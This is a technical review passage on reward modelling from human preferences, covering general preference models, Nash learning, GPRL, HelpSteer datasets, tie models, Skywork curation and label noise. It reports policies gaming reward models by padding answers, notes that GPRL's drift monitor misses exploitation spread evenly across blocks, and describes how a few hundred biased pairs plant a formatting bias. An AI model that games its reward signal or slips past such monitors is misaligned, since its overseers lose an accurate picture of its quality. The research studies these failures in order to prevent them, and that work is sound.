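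To test the GPM on cyclic preferences, the researchers built four datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses rated for qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. In each dataset, the preferences formed a cycle through three of these qualities. The GPM predicted every test comparison correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 62.9%. A ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so Bradley–Terry was close to its ceiling of 67% on three of the datasets. These cycles were built into the data, so the result doesn't show how common cycles are in ordinary preference data.

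The GPM also beat Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, the earlier version of RewardBench 2. Average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter network, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These are the best results from four vector sizes, although all four beat Bradley–Terry. RewardBench does not test cycles, so the extra numbers in each vector may have helped for another reason, such as making the model easier to train.

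### Training a policy when no response is best

In a cycle, every response loses to some other response, so a policy cannot simply look for the best one. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. It solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where P(π beats π′) is the probability that a response from policy π beats one from policy π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. In the 120° cycle, a policy that always answers A loses 70% of the time to one that always answers C. A policy that gives A, B and C a third of the time each wins half its comparisons against any mixture of the three. That equal mixture is the equilibrium.

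If one response beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. In the earlier utility example, C beat both D and E 60% of the time, so Nash learning would choose C, although Bradley–Terry ranked D first. But the method doesn't help the minority in the Pell Grant example. Since 60% of users preferred the answer that left out the grant, the equilibrium policy would always leave it out. A KL penalty would make this result less extreme.

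Zhang and colleagues train policies in rounds with General Preference Optimization (GPO). The policy writes several responses to each prompt, the GPM compares them with one another, and training makes responses with high average scores more likely. A response's average therefore depends on what else the policy writes. If the policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the average scores in the 120° cycle are 0 for A, −0.35 for B and 0.35 for C. Training then favours C, and as C becomes more common, B's average rises. The policy can keep circling in this way. The paper's convergence proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers the average of the policies from all rounds, not the final policy.

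The equilibrium also depends on the preference model being accurate. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compared a small Nash-trained policy with two policies from other game-based methods. With a separate language model as judge, the Nash-trained policy won only about 45% of its comparisons against each. An exact equilibrium policy under the judge's preferences would have won at least half. Errors in the preference model, incomplete training and the KL penalty could each explain the shortfall.

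### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

GPO combines all the blocks into one average score before updating the policy. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, May 2026) introduces GPRL, which keeps the blocks separate for longer. GPRL adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt and receives a reward for each. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

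GPRL computes a separate advantage in each block. In the main experiments, the policy writes eight responses and the GPM has three blocks. Within each block, a response's score is the average of its scores against the other seven. GPRL converts these averages to advantages using that block's mean and standard deviation, then takes the sum of the three advantages, weighted by the GPM's weights.

If a padded answer scores 1.5 standard deviations above the group mean in one block and 1 below it in each of the other two, its total advantage with equal weights is −0.5, so training makes it less likely. If it scores only 0.5 below the mean in each of the other two, the total is +0.5 and training makes padding more likely. Normalising the blocks separately matters because their raw scores can vary by different amounts. If scores in one block varied ten times as much as in the others, a shared standard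 deviation would leave the other two with little influence.

Umer and colleagues prove that an exploiting answer that leads in one block gets a lower total advantage than a balanced answer if the balanced answer has a larger weighted lead in the other blocks. This follows from how GPRL adds up the advantages, and doesn't guarantee that real exploits meet the condition. The paper's contrast assumes a scalar reward that already scores the exploiting answer higher, so it doesn't follow that every scalar reward would favour the exploit.

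### The drift monitor and controller

Exploitation might still concentrate in one block as training continues. GPRL therefore measures how much the eight responses differ in each block. It divides each block's variance by the total, which gives three shares α that add up to one, and compares them with the shares at the start of training:

D(t) = Σ αₗ(t) · log(αₗ(t) / αₗ(0)).

The drift is the KL divergence of the current variance shares from the initial ones. If three blocks each start with a third of the variance and one grows to 60% while the other two shrink equally, the drift is 0.15. If it grows to 70%, the drift is 0.28.

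When the drift exceeds 0.20, a controller multiplies each block's weight by the square root of αₗ(0) / αₗ(t), then rescales the multipliers so that they average 1. With shares of 70%, 15% and 15%, the first correction changes equal weights to 0.56, 1.22 and 1.22. Each correction also raises the KL coefficient β by 50% until it reaches a cap. When the drift falls back to 0.20 or below, the weights and β gradually return to their original values.

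Concentration in one block can also be legitimate, because a prompt may call for one quality above all others. When Umer and colleagues lowered the trigger to 0.05, the policy did slightly worse than with no controller. The monitor would also fail to detect a policy that exploited errors in all three blocks equally, because their shares wouldn't change. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that GPRL cannot recover a quality that the GPM doesn't represent.

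### Results and counter-evidence

The policies in the main comparison started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. GPT-4-Turbo judged their answers to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0 against its own. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate. The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter reward models after three rounds or epochs. SPPO (self-play preference optimisation) is another method that trains in rounds. The figures for SPPO and GPO match those Zhang and colleagues had published.

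| Training method | Length-controlled wins, Bradley–Terry | Length-controlled wins, GPM | Raw wins, Bradley–Terry | Raw wins, GPM | Change in answer length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 42.55% | 39.45% | 40.92% | 41.64% | +22% |
| GPO | 40.37% | 38.98% | 38.56% | 41.54% | +65% |
| GRPO with Bradley–Terry, GPRL with GPM | 41.92% | 56.51% | 40.51% | 48.33% | −15% |

With both older methods, the GPM raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-controlled one. The same happened with 2-billion-parameter reward models. The policies had learned to write much longer answers, so a more expressive preference model did not by itself prevent them from exploiting length. Zhang and colleagues emphasised the raw win rates, which made the GPM look better than the length-controlled results did.

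GPRL reversed this pattern, beating the scalar baseline by 14.59 points with shorter answers. It also led on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench. The number of blocks made the biggest difference. With one block, GPRL won 44.21% of length-controlled comparisons, close to the scalar baseline. It won 51.86% with two blocks, 56.51% with three and 55.74% with six. Replacing separate normalisation with a shared mean and standard deviation lowered the result to 52.34% and made answers almost a third longer.

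The evidence for the controller is mixed. After five epochs, the win rate was 56.47% with the controller and 47.82% without it, down from 52.84% after three. But after two epochs, the run without the controller was ahead, 55.92% to 53.96%. Drift in that run was only 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, well below the trigger, even though the controller had apparently already raised the win rate by 3.67 points. Drift might have crossed the trigger earlier and then fallen, or the runs might have differed by chance. The tables give single figures without error ranges, so it isn't possible to tell which from them.

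The main runs set all the prompt-dependent weights to 1, so the results don't test that part of the design. An appendix gives 43.18% for the scalar baseline instead of 41.92%, which would reduce GPRL's lead only slightly. More importantly, AlpacaEval compares every answer with one fixed opponent, so it doesn't test cycles. The improvement may have come from keeping several qualities separate during training, which ordinary scores for each quality could also do. Umer and colleagues did not include a baseline that combined several scalar rewards with the same normalisation.

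### When a single score learns faster

The flexibility to represent cycles can be a disadvantage when preferences do follow a scalar reward. In a paper mainly about searching for comparisons that preference models get wrong, Formenti and colleagues make this argument with a toy example. They assume K responses with true rewards r and

P(A beats B) = ½ + r(A) − r(B).

Annotators compare every pair n times. One estimator simply uses the observed win rate for each pair. Another estimates each response's reward from all its comparisons, then uses the rewards to predict every pair. With M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs, the largest error in any predicted probability is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

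- √(log(2M/δ) / 2n) if the estimator treats each pair separately, and
- √(2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / (nK²)) if it estimates rewards.

With K responses, the bound for estimating each pair separately is larger than the reward estimator's bound by a factor of order √K. With 100 annotations per pair and δ = 0.05, increasing the number of responses from 16 to 64 raises the bound for separate pairs from about 21 to 24 percentage points and lowers the reward estimator's bound from about 9 to 5. The reward estimator benefits from more responses because every comparison involving a response A helps to estimate A's reward, which improves the predictions for all of A's other pairs.

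The argument doesn't apply directly to the GPM. Its network also shares information between comparisons by giving each response one vector, so its disadvantage is probably smaller than for an estimator that learns every pair separately. The formulas also give only upper limits on the error, so actual errors may be much lower. Still, the example illustrates a drawback of dropping the scalar assumption. Although more data cannot remove a Bradley–Terry model's error on cyclic preferences, a more flexible model may need more data to learn preferences that a single score could describe. If most cycles in a dataset are noise, the flexible model may also use some of its capacity to learn that noise.

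## The HelpSteer datasets: recording strength of preference and reasons

A comparison alone does not record how strongly an annotator prefers a response or why. The labels in the Pell Grant example therefore did not show that the minority cared far more than the majority, and those in the merged HH-RLHF data did not show which criterion each annotator had applied. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, annotators also recorded the strength of their preferences and their reasons.

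### What the annotators recorded

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare two responses to each prompt. The annotators first rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose one of six scores, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), and wrote a justification. They could reject both responses as invalid. The researchers did not allow ties, because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences.

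Three to five people scored each pair. The researchers kept the three scores closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest scores spanned more than two points, then dropped the 22% of the remaining pairs whose average rounded to 0, which left 7,118.

The measure of agreement was a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalises large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw scores, 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second. Much of this rise was automatic, because removing scores that disagree raises the agreement among the rest.

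The filter can also remove the information that recording strength was meant to add. Suppose five people judge the Pell Grant answers. Three say the answer without the grant is slightly better (−1 each), and two say the answer that explains it is much better (3 each). The filter keeps the three closest scores, which are all −1, so the dataset records "slightly better" with perfect agreement and omits the two strong objections. With only three annotators and scores of −1, −1 and 3, the filter would discard the whole pair.

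For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 pairs using the same scale and similar filters. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions took part, including specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Kappa after filtering was 0.890.

### Three losses for one pair

Suppose annotators called one response "better" than the other, so the strength m is 2, and the reward model currently scores it 1 point higher. The table compares three losses for this pair. The correction is how strongly a training step pushes the two scores apart.

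| Loss | Formula | Loss at gap 1 | Correction at gap 1 | Correction at gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(gap) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Margin | −log σ(gap − m) | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Scaled | −m · log σ(gap) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

The plain Bradley–Terry loss does not use m. The margin loss, which Meta introduced with its Llama 2 models in 2023, sets a larger target gap for stronger preferences. With m = 2, a gap of 3 produces the same correction that the plain loss produces at a gap of 1. The scaled loss, which NVIDIA introduced in 2024, multiplies the plain loss by m, so a pair with m = 2 has the same effect as including it in the dataset twice. This gives strong preferences more weight when judgments conflict, but sets no target gap. If the five raw Pell Grant judgments were used directly for training, the plain loss would put the answer without the grant ahead by 0.41,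 as before, but the scaled loss would put the answer that explains it ahead by log(6/3) = 0.69.

Because annotators had both rated and compared the same responses, *HelpSteer2-Preference* also tests these losses against regression, which trains a model to predict each response's rating. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On RewardBench, the regression model trained to predict only helpfulness scored 93.0, and the one trained to predict all five attributes scored 92.4. The table gives the scores for the comparison losses, first on their own and then as a second stage of training after helpfulness regression.

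| Loss | Comparisons only | After regression |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression on helpfulness and the scaled loss differed by only 0.3 points, less than the sampling error of roughly half a point expected with RewardBench's 2,985 test pairs. Combining regression with a comparison loss helped only when that loss was the scaled one, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Comparisons do add information to ratings, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Extending the weight changes from the second stage by a factor of 1.52 raised the score to 94.1, which put the model first on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

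The researchers then used this model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a policy, which raised its Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0. Its answers on another benchmark became 27% longer, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 also rose, from 38.1% to 57.6%, so longer answers probably don't fully explain the improvement.

By May 2025, NVIDIA's researchers considered RewardBench too easy for the best models and distorted by quirks in its test pairs, and they used two harder benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The 2024 reward model scored 70.7 on RM-Bench and 66.9 on JudgeBench. The best results for Bradley–Terry models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* were 82.4 on RM-Bench, from a model trained only on the multilingual pairs, and 73.7 on JudgeBench, from one trained only on the English pairs. Much of the improvement came from a newer base model, which scored 77.3 and 68.6 when trained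 on the 2024 data, and 78.5 and 68.9 when trained on all the 2025 data.

The advantage of the scaled loss has also been inconsistent. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models on each of the two HelpSteer generations. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six cases on RewardBench but lost to it in four of the six on RM-Bench.

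### Ties and thresholds

An annotator who sees no difference but has to choose may simply pick at random. The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 gives ties their own probability. It assumes that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α. If A's score exceeds B's by d, then

P(A wins) = σ(d − α), P(B wins) = σ(−d − α),

and the remaining probability belongs to a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set α to log 3, or about 1.1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. At a gap of 1, A then wins 48% of the time, B wins 11%, and the rest are ties. The loss for a recorded tie is −log P(tie), which pulls the two scores together.

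Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. When there is a winner, the odds are the same as in Bradley–Terry, 2.7 to 1 for a gap of 1. Under Rao–Kupper with α = log 3, the odds for the same gap are 4.4 to 1.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyze the case where annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model but have to pick a winner. If annotators choose at random when two responses tie, each response wins half the ties, so in the example above A wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model then learns a gap of 0.77 instead of 1. Counting each tie as half a win and half a loss, a simple treatment that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes, has the same effect on average.

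HelpSteer's researchers left out pairs with an average of 0 because they feared these would add noise. Experiments by Chen and colleagues support that choice when the loss cannot represent ties. When they added nearly equal pairs to direct preference optimisation and treated one side as the clear winner, translation and summarisation got worse. With either tie model, the same pairs did not cause this harm and kept the policy closer to its starting point. However, Chen and colleagues selected the pairs by automatic scores, so people might not have called all of them ties.

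The Rao–Kupper model can also be extended to represent strength of preference. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that it is an ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ordered categories, with one threshold on each side of zero. More thresholds can separate "slightly better" from "better" and "better" from "much better". Afsharrad and colleagues learn these thresholds together with the reward, so developers don't have to decide in advance how large a gap in reward counts as "much better".

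The version with the same thresholds in both directions performed best in 7 of the 12 tests, which covered two benchmarks, three base models and two datasets. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact strength of preference 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The corresponding figures were 16.1% and 48.7% when thresholds were fitted to an already trained margin model.

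### A distribution over grades

The ordinal probabilistic reward model puts each response into ordered categories, whereas thresholds do this for the gap between two responses. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a language model takes a prompt and a response, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next token become a distribution over grades. The probability that response A beats response B is the total probability of all pairs of grades in which A's grade is higher. Suppose A gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, while B gets a 6 or a 4 with probability 0.5 each. A's 7 always wins and its 5 wins half the time, so A wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Each response's final score is its average grade, which is 6.2 for A and 5 for B.

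This resembles the categorical version of distributional preference learning, except that equal grades count as zero rather than half a win. If both responses certainly deserve a 6, each has probability 0 of beating the other, although one of them must win a forced choice. Training therefore pushes the preferred response's grade up and the other's down even when they are equally good.

The comparisons determine only the order of the grades, not whether a 7 is good in absolute terms. A second method, region flooding tuning, uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" for single responses and steers their grades towards 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. The method enlarges the rewarded set of grade pairs into a triangle, because rewarding any grade inside the right region would not push the grades of the two responses further apart.

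The best model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 74.2 over four benchmarks, against 71.3 for GPT-4o, the strongest earlier model in the comparison. In a fairer test that changed only the loss, the new model beat Bradley–Terry by 1.1 to 2.1 points. On role-playing prompts, a Bradley–Terry loss that accounted for preference strength nearly matched the new model when training included general data, scoring 67.9 against 68.1. Adding the quality labels raised the new model's score to 70.2.

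Quality labels also cut the calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. That test favored the labels because it grouped scores into the same three quality levels used in tuning. On the four benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter model's average fell slightly with region flooding, to 73.9. The researchers suspect that the general-domain labels, which an AI assigned with only simple manual correction, were too noisy.

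### When annotators use the scale differently

All these methods assume that "much better" means roughly the same thing to different people. If one annotator reserves it for dangerous errors and another uses it for clumsy phrasing, the scaled loss still gives both judgments three times the weight of a slight preference. The raw agreement of 0.489 in HelpSteer2 is a reason to doubt this assumption, although it mixes disagreement about strength with disagreement about the winner.

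In the 2025 data, the scores for general, science and programming prompts clustered near −2 and 2, while those for multilingual prompts clustered near 0. The annotators for the multilingual prompts came from a different vendor, Translated, while Scale AI supplied the rest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that the vendors may have trained annotators to be more or less willing to give extreme scores, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the responses closer in quality. The 2024 data weaken the vendor explanation, because Scale AI supplied those annotators too and their scores also clustered near 0.

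In the 2024 data, the preference strengths had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. This is some evidence that the strengths are meaningful, but it mostly shows that annotators were consistent with themselves, because the same people gave the ratings and the strengths in one sitting.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested their learned thresholds on labels they had deliberately corrupted. Moving labels by one level had almost no effect on RewardBench accuracy, even when they moved every label. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones didn't visibly reduce accuracy either. Shared thresholds can adjust for a shift that affects all annotators, but they can't represent a strict annotator and a lenient one at the same time. Separate thresholds for each annotator might be able to, if the dataset recorded who made each judgment and each person made enough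 of them. Until someone tests that, it is safer to use strength as a rough weight than to treat it as a measurement of how much better a response is.

### Reasons as training data

Written reasons avoid the numerical scale, but they are harder to learn from. *HelpSteer2-Preference* includes a model trained to imitate the annotators' justifications and then name the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a model trained only to name the winner and 92.7 for one trained with the scaled loss. The researchers caution that their roughly 6,600 free-form examples may have been too few or too loosely structured.

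A generative reward model also writes a critique before it gives a score, but its training can reward accurate scores rather than imitation of people's reasons. In 2025, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train such a model on all the HelpSteer3 comparisons. It reached 82.7 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench, compared with 78.5 and 68.9 for a scaled Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques per response raised the results to 84.0 and 78.6. The critiques may not explain the whole improvement, because the generative model started from a different language model that already reasoned before answering. An attempt to train a generative reward model from the Bradley–Terry version's base model had failed. Each judgment also took more than 100 times as much computation, which matters when training a policy requires scores for millions of responses.

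Another approach turns reasons into criteria that a reward model can check. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with paragraphs that people wrote about individual HelpSteer3 responses. A language model extracted principles with yes-or-no answers, such as "code readability: no", and quoted the passage that supported each one. The researchers kept a principle only if all three annotators had raised something similar, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. In a small check, the majority of three volunteers agreed with 88.9% of the extracted judgments.

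They chose yes-or-no answers partly because people would struggle to agree on where "concise" ends and "very concise" begins on a scale. The reward model takes a principle as part of its input, so the annotator's criterion is no longer hidden context. The model's score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

The principle-based model scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, while a Bradley–Terry model with the same base model, prompts and responses scored 78.5 and 68.9. *RLBFF* also tested RM-R1, a generative model trained on comparisons to write its own rubric before judging. RM-R1 did about as well as the principle-based model on RM-Bench (83.9) but scored only 66.0 on JudgeBench.

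However, for each category of test question, the researchers gave the principle-based model the principle that best described what the benchmark was testing. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question instead, the model's JudgeBench score fell to 70.9, only 2 points above Bradley–Terry. Most of its lead on that benchmark therefore came from matching the principle to the category.

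In policy training, each prompt came with a principle from the human feedback. Training with the principle-based reward model raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, from 44.0 to 55.6 on a newer version of Arena-Hard, while training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it only to 47.5. The principle-based model also generated reasoning before each judgment, so the result reflects both explicit principles and extra computation.

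## Skywork-Reward-V2: curating 40 million comparisons

The HelpSteer datasets contain tens of thousands of comparisons that annotators made specifically for training reward models. Millions more are freely available online, but many of their labels are unreliable. Skywork AI, a Chinese company, gathered 40 million comparisons from over 40 public sources and used a much smaller set of human-checked labels to decide which of the rest to trust. In more than 99% of the samples, language models wrote the prompt, the responses or both. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes this curation and the eight reward models the company released in July 2025.

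### From human checks to automatic filtering

The work began with 80,000 pairs from Skywork's previous dataset. Language models described each pair: the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, which qualities the user would want, and how to judge that pair. Human annotators checked these descriptions and then chose the better response. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they could not let a language model choose the better response.

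Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total, although the paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000 for the number of pairs that people fully verified.

The verified labels then guided AI annotators over eight rounds. In each round, the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on AI-labelled pairs, tested it on verified ones, and searched the unverified pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong. Several language models judged each new pair repeatedly after reading up to eight similar examples with human-verified labels, and their combined judgment became the new label. This first stage covered about a million pairs.

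The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotation. It used the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified pairs. The researchers kept a pair if the second model and either the first model or the AI annotators agreed with the recorded winner. In total, they kept 26 million pairs and discarded the other 14 million. They also trained an experimental model on the 26 million plus discarded pairs with winner and loser swapped.

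To test the filter, people judged random samples of its decisions. They agreed with the recorded winner in 86% of the kept pairs and with the swapped label in 92% of the flipped ones. When two older Skywork reward models did the filtering instead, agreement was 71% and 60%, so flipping labels based on their output would have been little better than choosing at random. If the 86% holds for the whole dataset, people would disagree with about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels.

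### Which parts of the curation helped

The researchers compared versions of the data using an early collection of 16 million pairs. The table gives the reward model's average benchmark score after different rounds of the first stage.

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Filtered, plus flipped pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
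| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance, plus flipped pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 74.5 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage made the reward model no better than the one trained on the starting data. With curated data, the scores kept rising, most of all in the second stage. Flipping a label helps only if the filter is usually right about which labels are wrong. Flipped pairs added 4 points by round 8 when human labels had guided the filter, but only 0.3 when they had not.

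The advantage of human guidance depended largely on the information and tools the annotators had. In a test on the first round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Adding the AI-written descriptions raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and other tools raised it to 3.2. The annotators labelled a different subset of the data under each condition, and the choice of subset alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise. Filtering with AI annotators alone improved the model by 0.1 points.

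### Benchmark results

Skywork's best standard model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. The experimental model with flipped pairs averaged 88.6. Both Skywork models used the plain Bradley–Terry loss. On RM-Bench, the standard model scored 92.8, compared with 84.0 for NVIDIA's generative model when it averaged 32 critiques. On JudgeBench, the scores were 80.0 and 78.6. In RM-Bench's hardest setting, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, the standard model scored 86.5 and the earlier 70-billion-parameter model scored 54.0.

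The score of 85.8 depended on the base model as well as the curated data. It came from a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, while one built on Qwen3-8B with the same 26 million pairs scored 79.3. The researchers removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter second check found no further contamination, but neither check would reliably catch a paraphrased test question. Reasoning models remained better at judging correctness. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest setting, scored 86.2 on JudgeBench, above both Skywork models.

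The gains carried over to policy training. On four chat benchmarks, a Llama-3.1-8B policy averaged 33.2 after imitating example answers. Reinforcement learning with Skywork's previous 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered this average to 31.6, while the new reward models raised it to 40.9 with 8 billion parameters and 38.2 with 4 billion. The new 4-billion-parameter model produced a better policy than the previous 8-billion-parameter model even though their RewardBench scores were almost the same (93.4 against 93.1).

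### What random flips do to a score

Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, but each recorded label has a 20% chance of being flipped. A then wins in two ways: someone prefers A and the label is correct, or someone prefers B and the label is wrong. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, simulate noise with the corresponding formula,

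recorded preference = (1 − ε) · q + ε · (1 − q),

where q is the true preference and ε the flip rate. Here it gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The fitted score gap falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

As with the misclicks in the carpet example, flips at a uniform rate below 50% preserve the order of the scores but shrink the gaps between them, which weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty. A developer can partly offset this by lowering β, but flips also change the gaps' relative sizes. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C 98.8% of the time. After 20% of the labels are flipped, that falls to 79%, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.34. The A–B and B–C gaps add up to 2.09, so no set of scores fits all three pairs exactly.

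Errors concentrated on hard prompts can do more damage than errors spread evenly at the same average rate. Suppose the flip rate is 5% on three quarters of the prompts and 65% on the rest, perhaps because most annotators share a misconception, as with bleach and wool. The average is still 20%. On the easy prompts, a true 90% preference appears as 86%, and the gap is 1.82. On the hard ones, it appears as 38%, and the gap is −0.49, so the reward model learns the wrong order. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only strengthen the evidence for that wrong order.

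In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the expected loss on an input with error rate ρ as (1 − ρ) times the loss against the correct label plus ρ times the loss against wrong ones. For binary labels, the wrong label therefore gets more weight than the correct one once ρ exceeds 50%. Even at an error rate of 40%, a true 90% preference would appear as 58%, and identifying the winner with the same confidence would take about 11 times as many comparisons as at an error rate of 20%.

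### A few hundred biased pairs

Wrong labels have much more influence when they all err in the same direction. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with about 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback and removed every sample that contained bold text or lists. They then added pairs whose two responses were identical except for the formatting, and labelled the formatted version as better. For each format, they tested the resulting reward models on 200 other such pairs. An unbiased model should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

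Adding about 500 biased pairs, equal to 0.7% of the baseline data, raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0% and for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%. About 100 pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists to 71.5%. By contrast, randomly flipping 0.7% of labels would lower a 90% preference only to 89.4%.

The biased pairs had such a large effect partly because the reward model could learn about formatting only from them. If many winning and losing responses had been formatted, it would probably have taken more biased pairs to produce the same effect. Still, the experiment explains why a low error rate alone doesn't make a dataset safe. Direct preference optimisation on labels from the biased reward models also passed the bias on to a Llama-3 model, which used bold text and lists more often than before.

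Removing formatted examples did not fully solve the problem either. The baseline model had no bold text in its training data, yet it still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. Such filtering also discards a lot of useful data, and Zhang and colleagues found that it produced weaker reward models.

### Three ways to handle noisy labels

The most direct remedy is to find suspect labels and remove or recheck them. Cleanlab, an open-source tool, finds them with a method called confident learning. It predicts each example's label with a classifier trained without that example, then flags the example if the classifier is unusually confident in a label other than the one given.

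Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab to look for label errors in five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset), 3.6% in the original HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP (which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments). Nobody confirmed that the flagged labels were wrong. If 39% of the labels in every part of HH-RLHF were randomly flipped, no reward model could match more than about 61% of its held-out labels. But the helpfulness-only model in the distributional-reward experiments matched 72.6% on the helpfulness part, so many of the flags, at least in that part, must have another cause. Some may reflect disagreement, and others may mark examples that were hard for the classifier.

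A second remedy keeps every label and changes the loss. If the flip rate ε is known, the loss becomes

loss = −log[(1 − ε) · σ(d) + ε · σ(−d)],

where d is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label after a possible flip. In the example with 20% flips, 74% of the labels favour A, so the best fit must satisfy 0.8 · σ(d) + 0.2 · σ(−d) = 0.74. This gives σ(d) = 0.9 and restores the original gap of 2.20.

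The correction also weakens the effect of labels that strongly contradict the reward model's scores. If the recorded winner scores 5 points below the loser, the plain loss pushes the scores towards the label with a strength of 0.99. The corrected loss pushes with a strength of only 0.02, because the label is much more likely to have been flipped than to be correct.

This works only if ε is right. Assuming 10% instead of 20% would give a gap of 1.39. Assuming 30% would imply an impossible true preference of 110%, so the gap would grow without limit. When errors are concentrated, even using the correct average of 20% makes the estimates worse. The reversed gap on the hard prompts grows from −0.49 to −0.85, and the gap on the easy prompts grows without limit. Kim and colleagues avoid assuming a flip rate by training policies for the worst case within a chosen distance of the recorded preference.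 But their method needs an estimate of how many people prefer each response. With a single yes-or-no label per pair, it reduces to ordinary direct preference optimisation unless the developer softens the labels first.

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar responses. Unlike the other reward models in this section, it learns from a good-or-bad label for each response.

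1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, and the reward model predicts a score for it.
2. The method computes a cost for matching each recorded label to each prediction. The cost is the squared distance between the two vectors plus the loss between the label and the prediction.
3. A solver finds the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the labels to predictions. This is a form of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost.
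4. The reward model trains on the matched labels and ignores the others.

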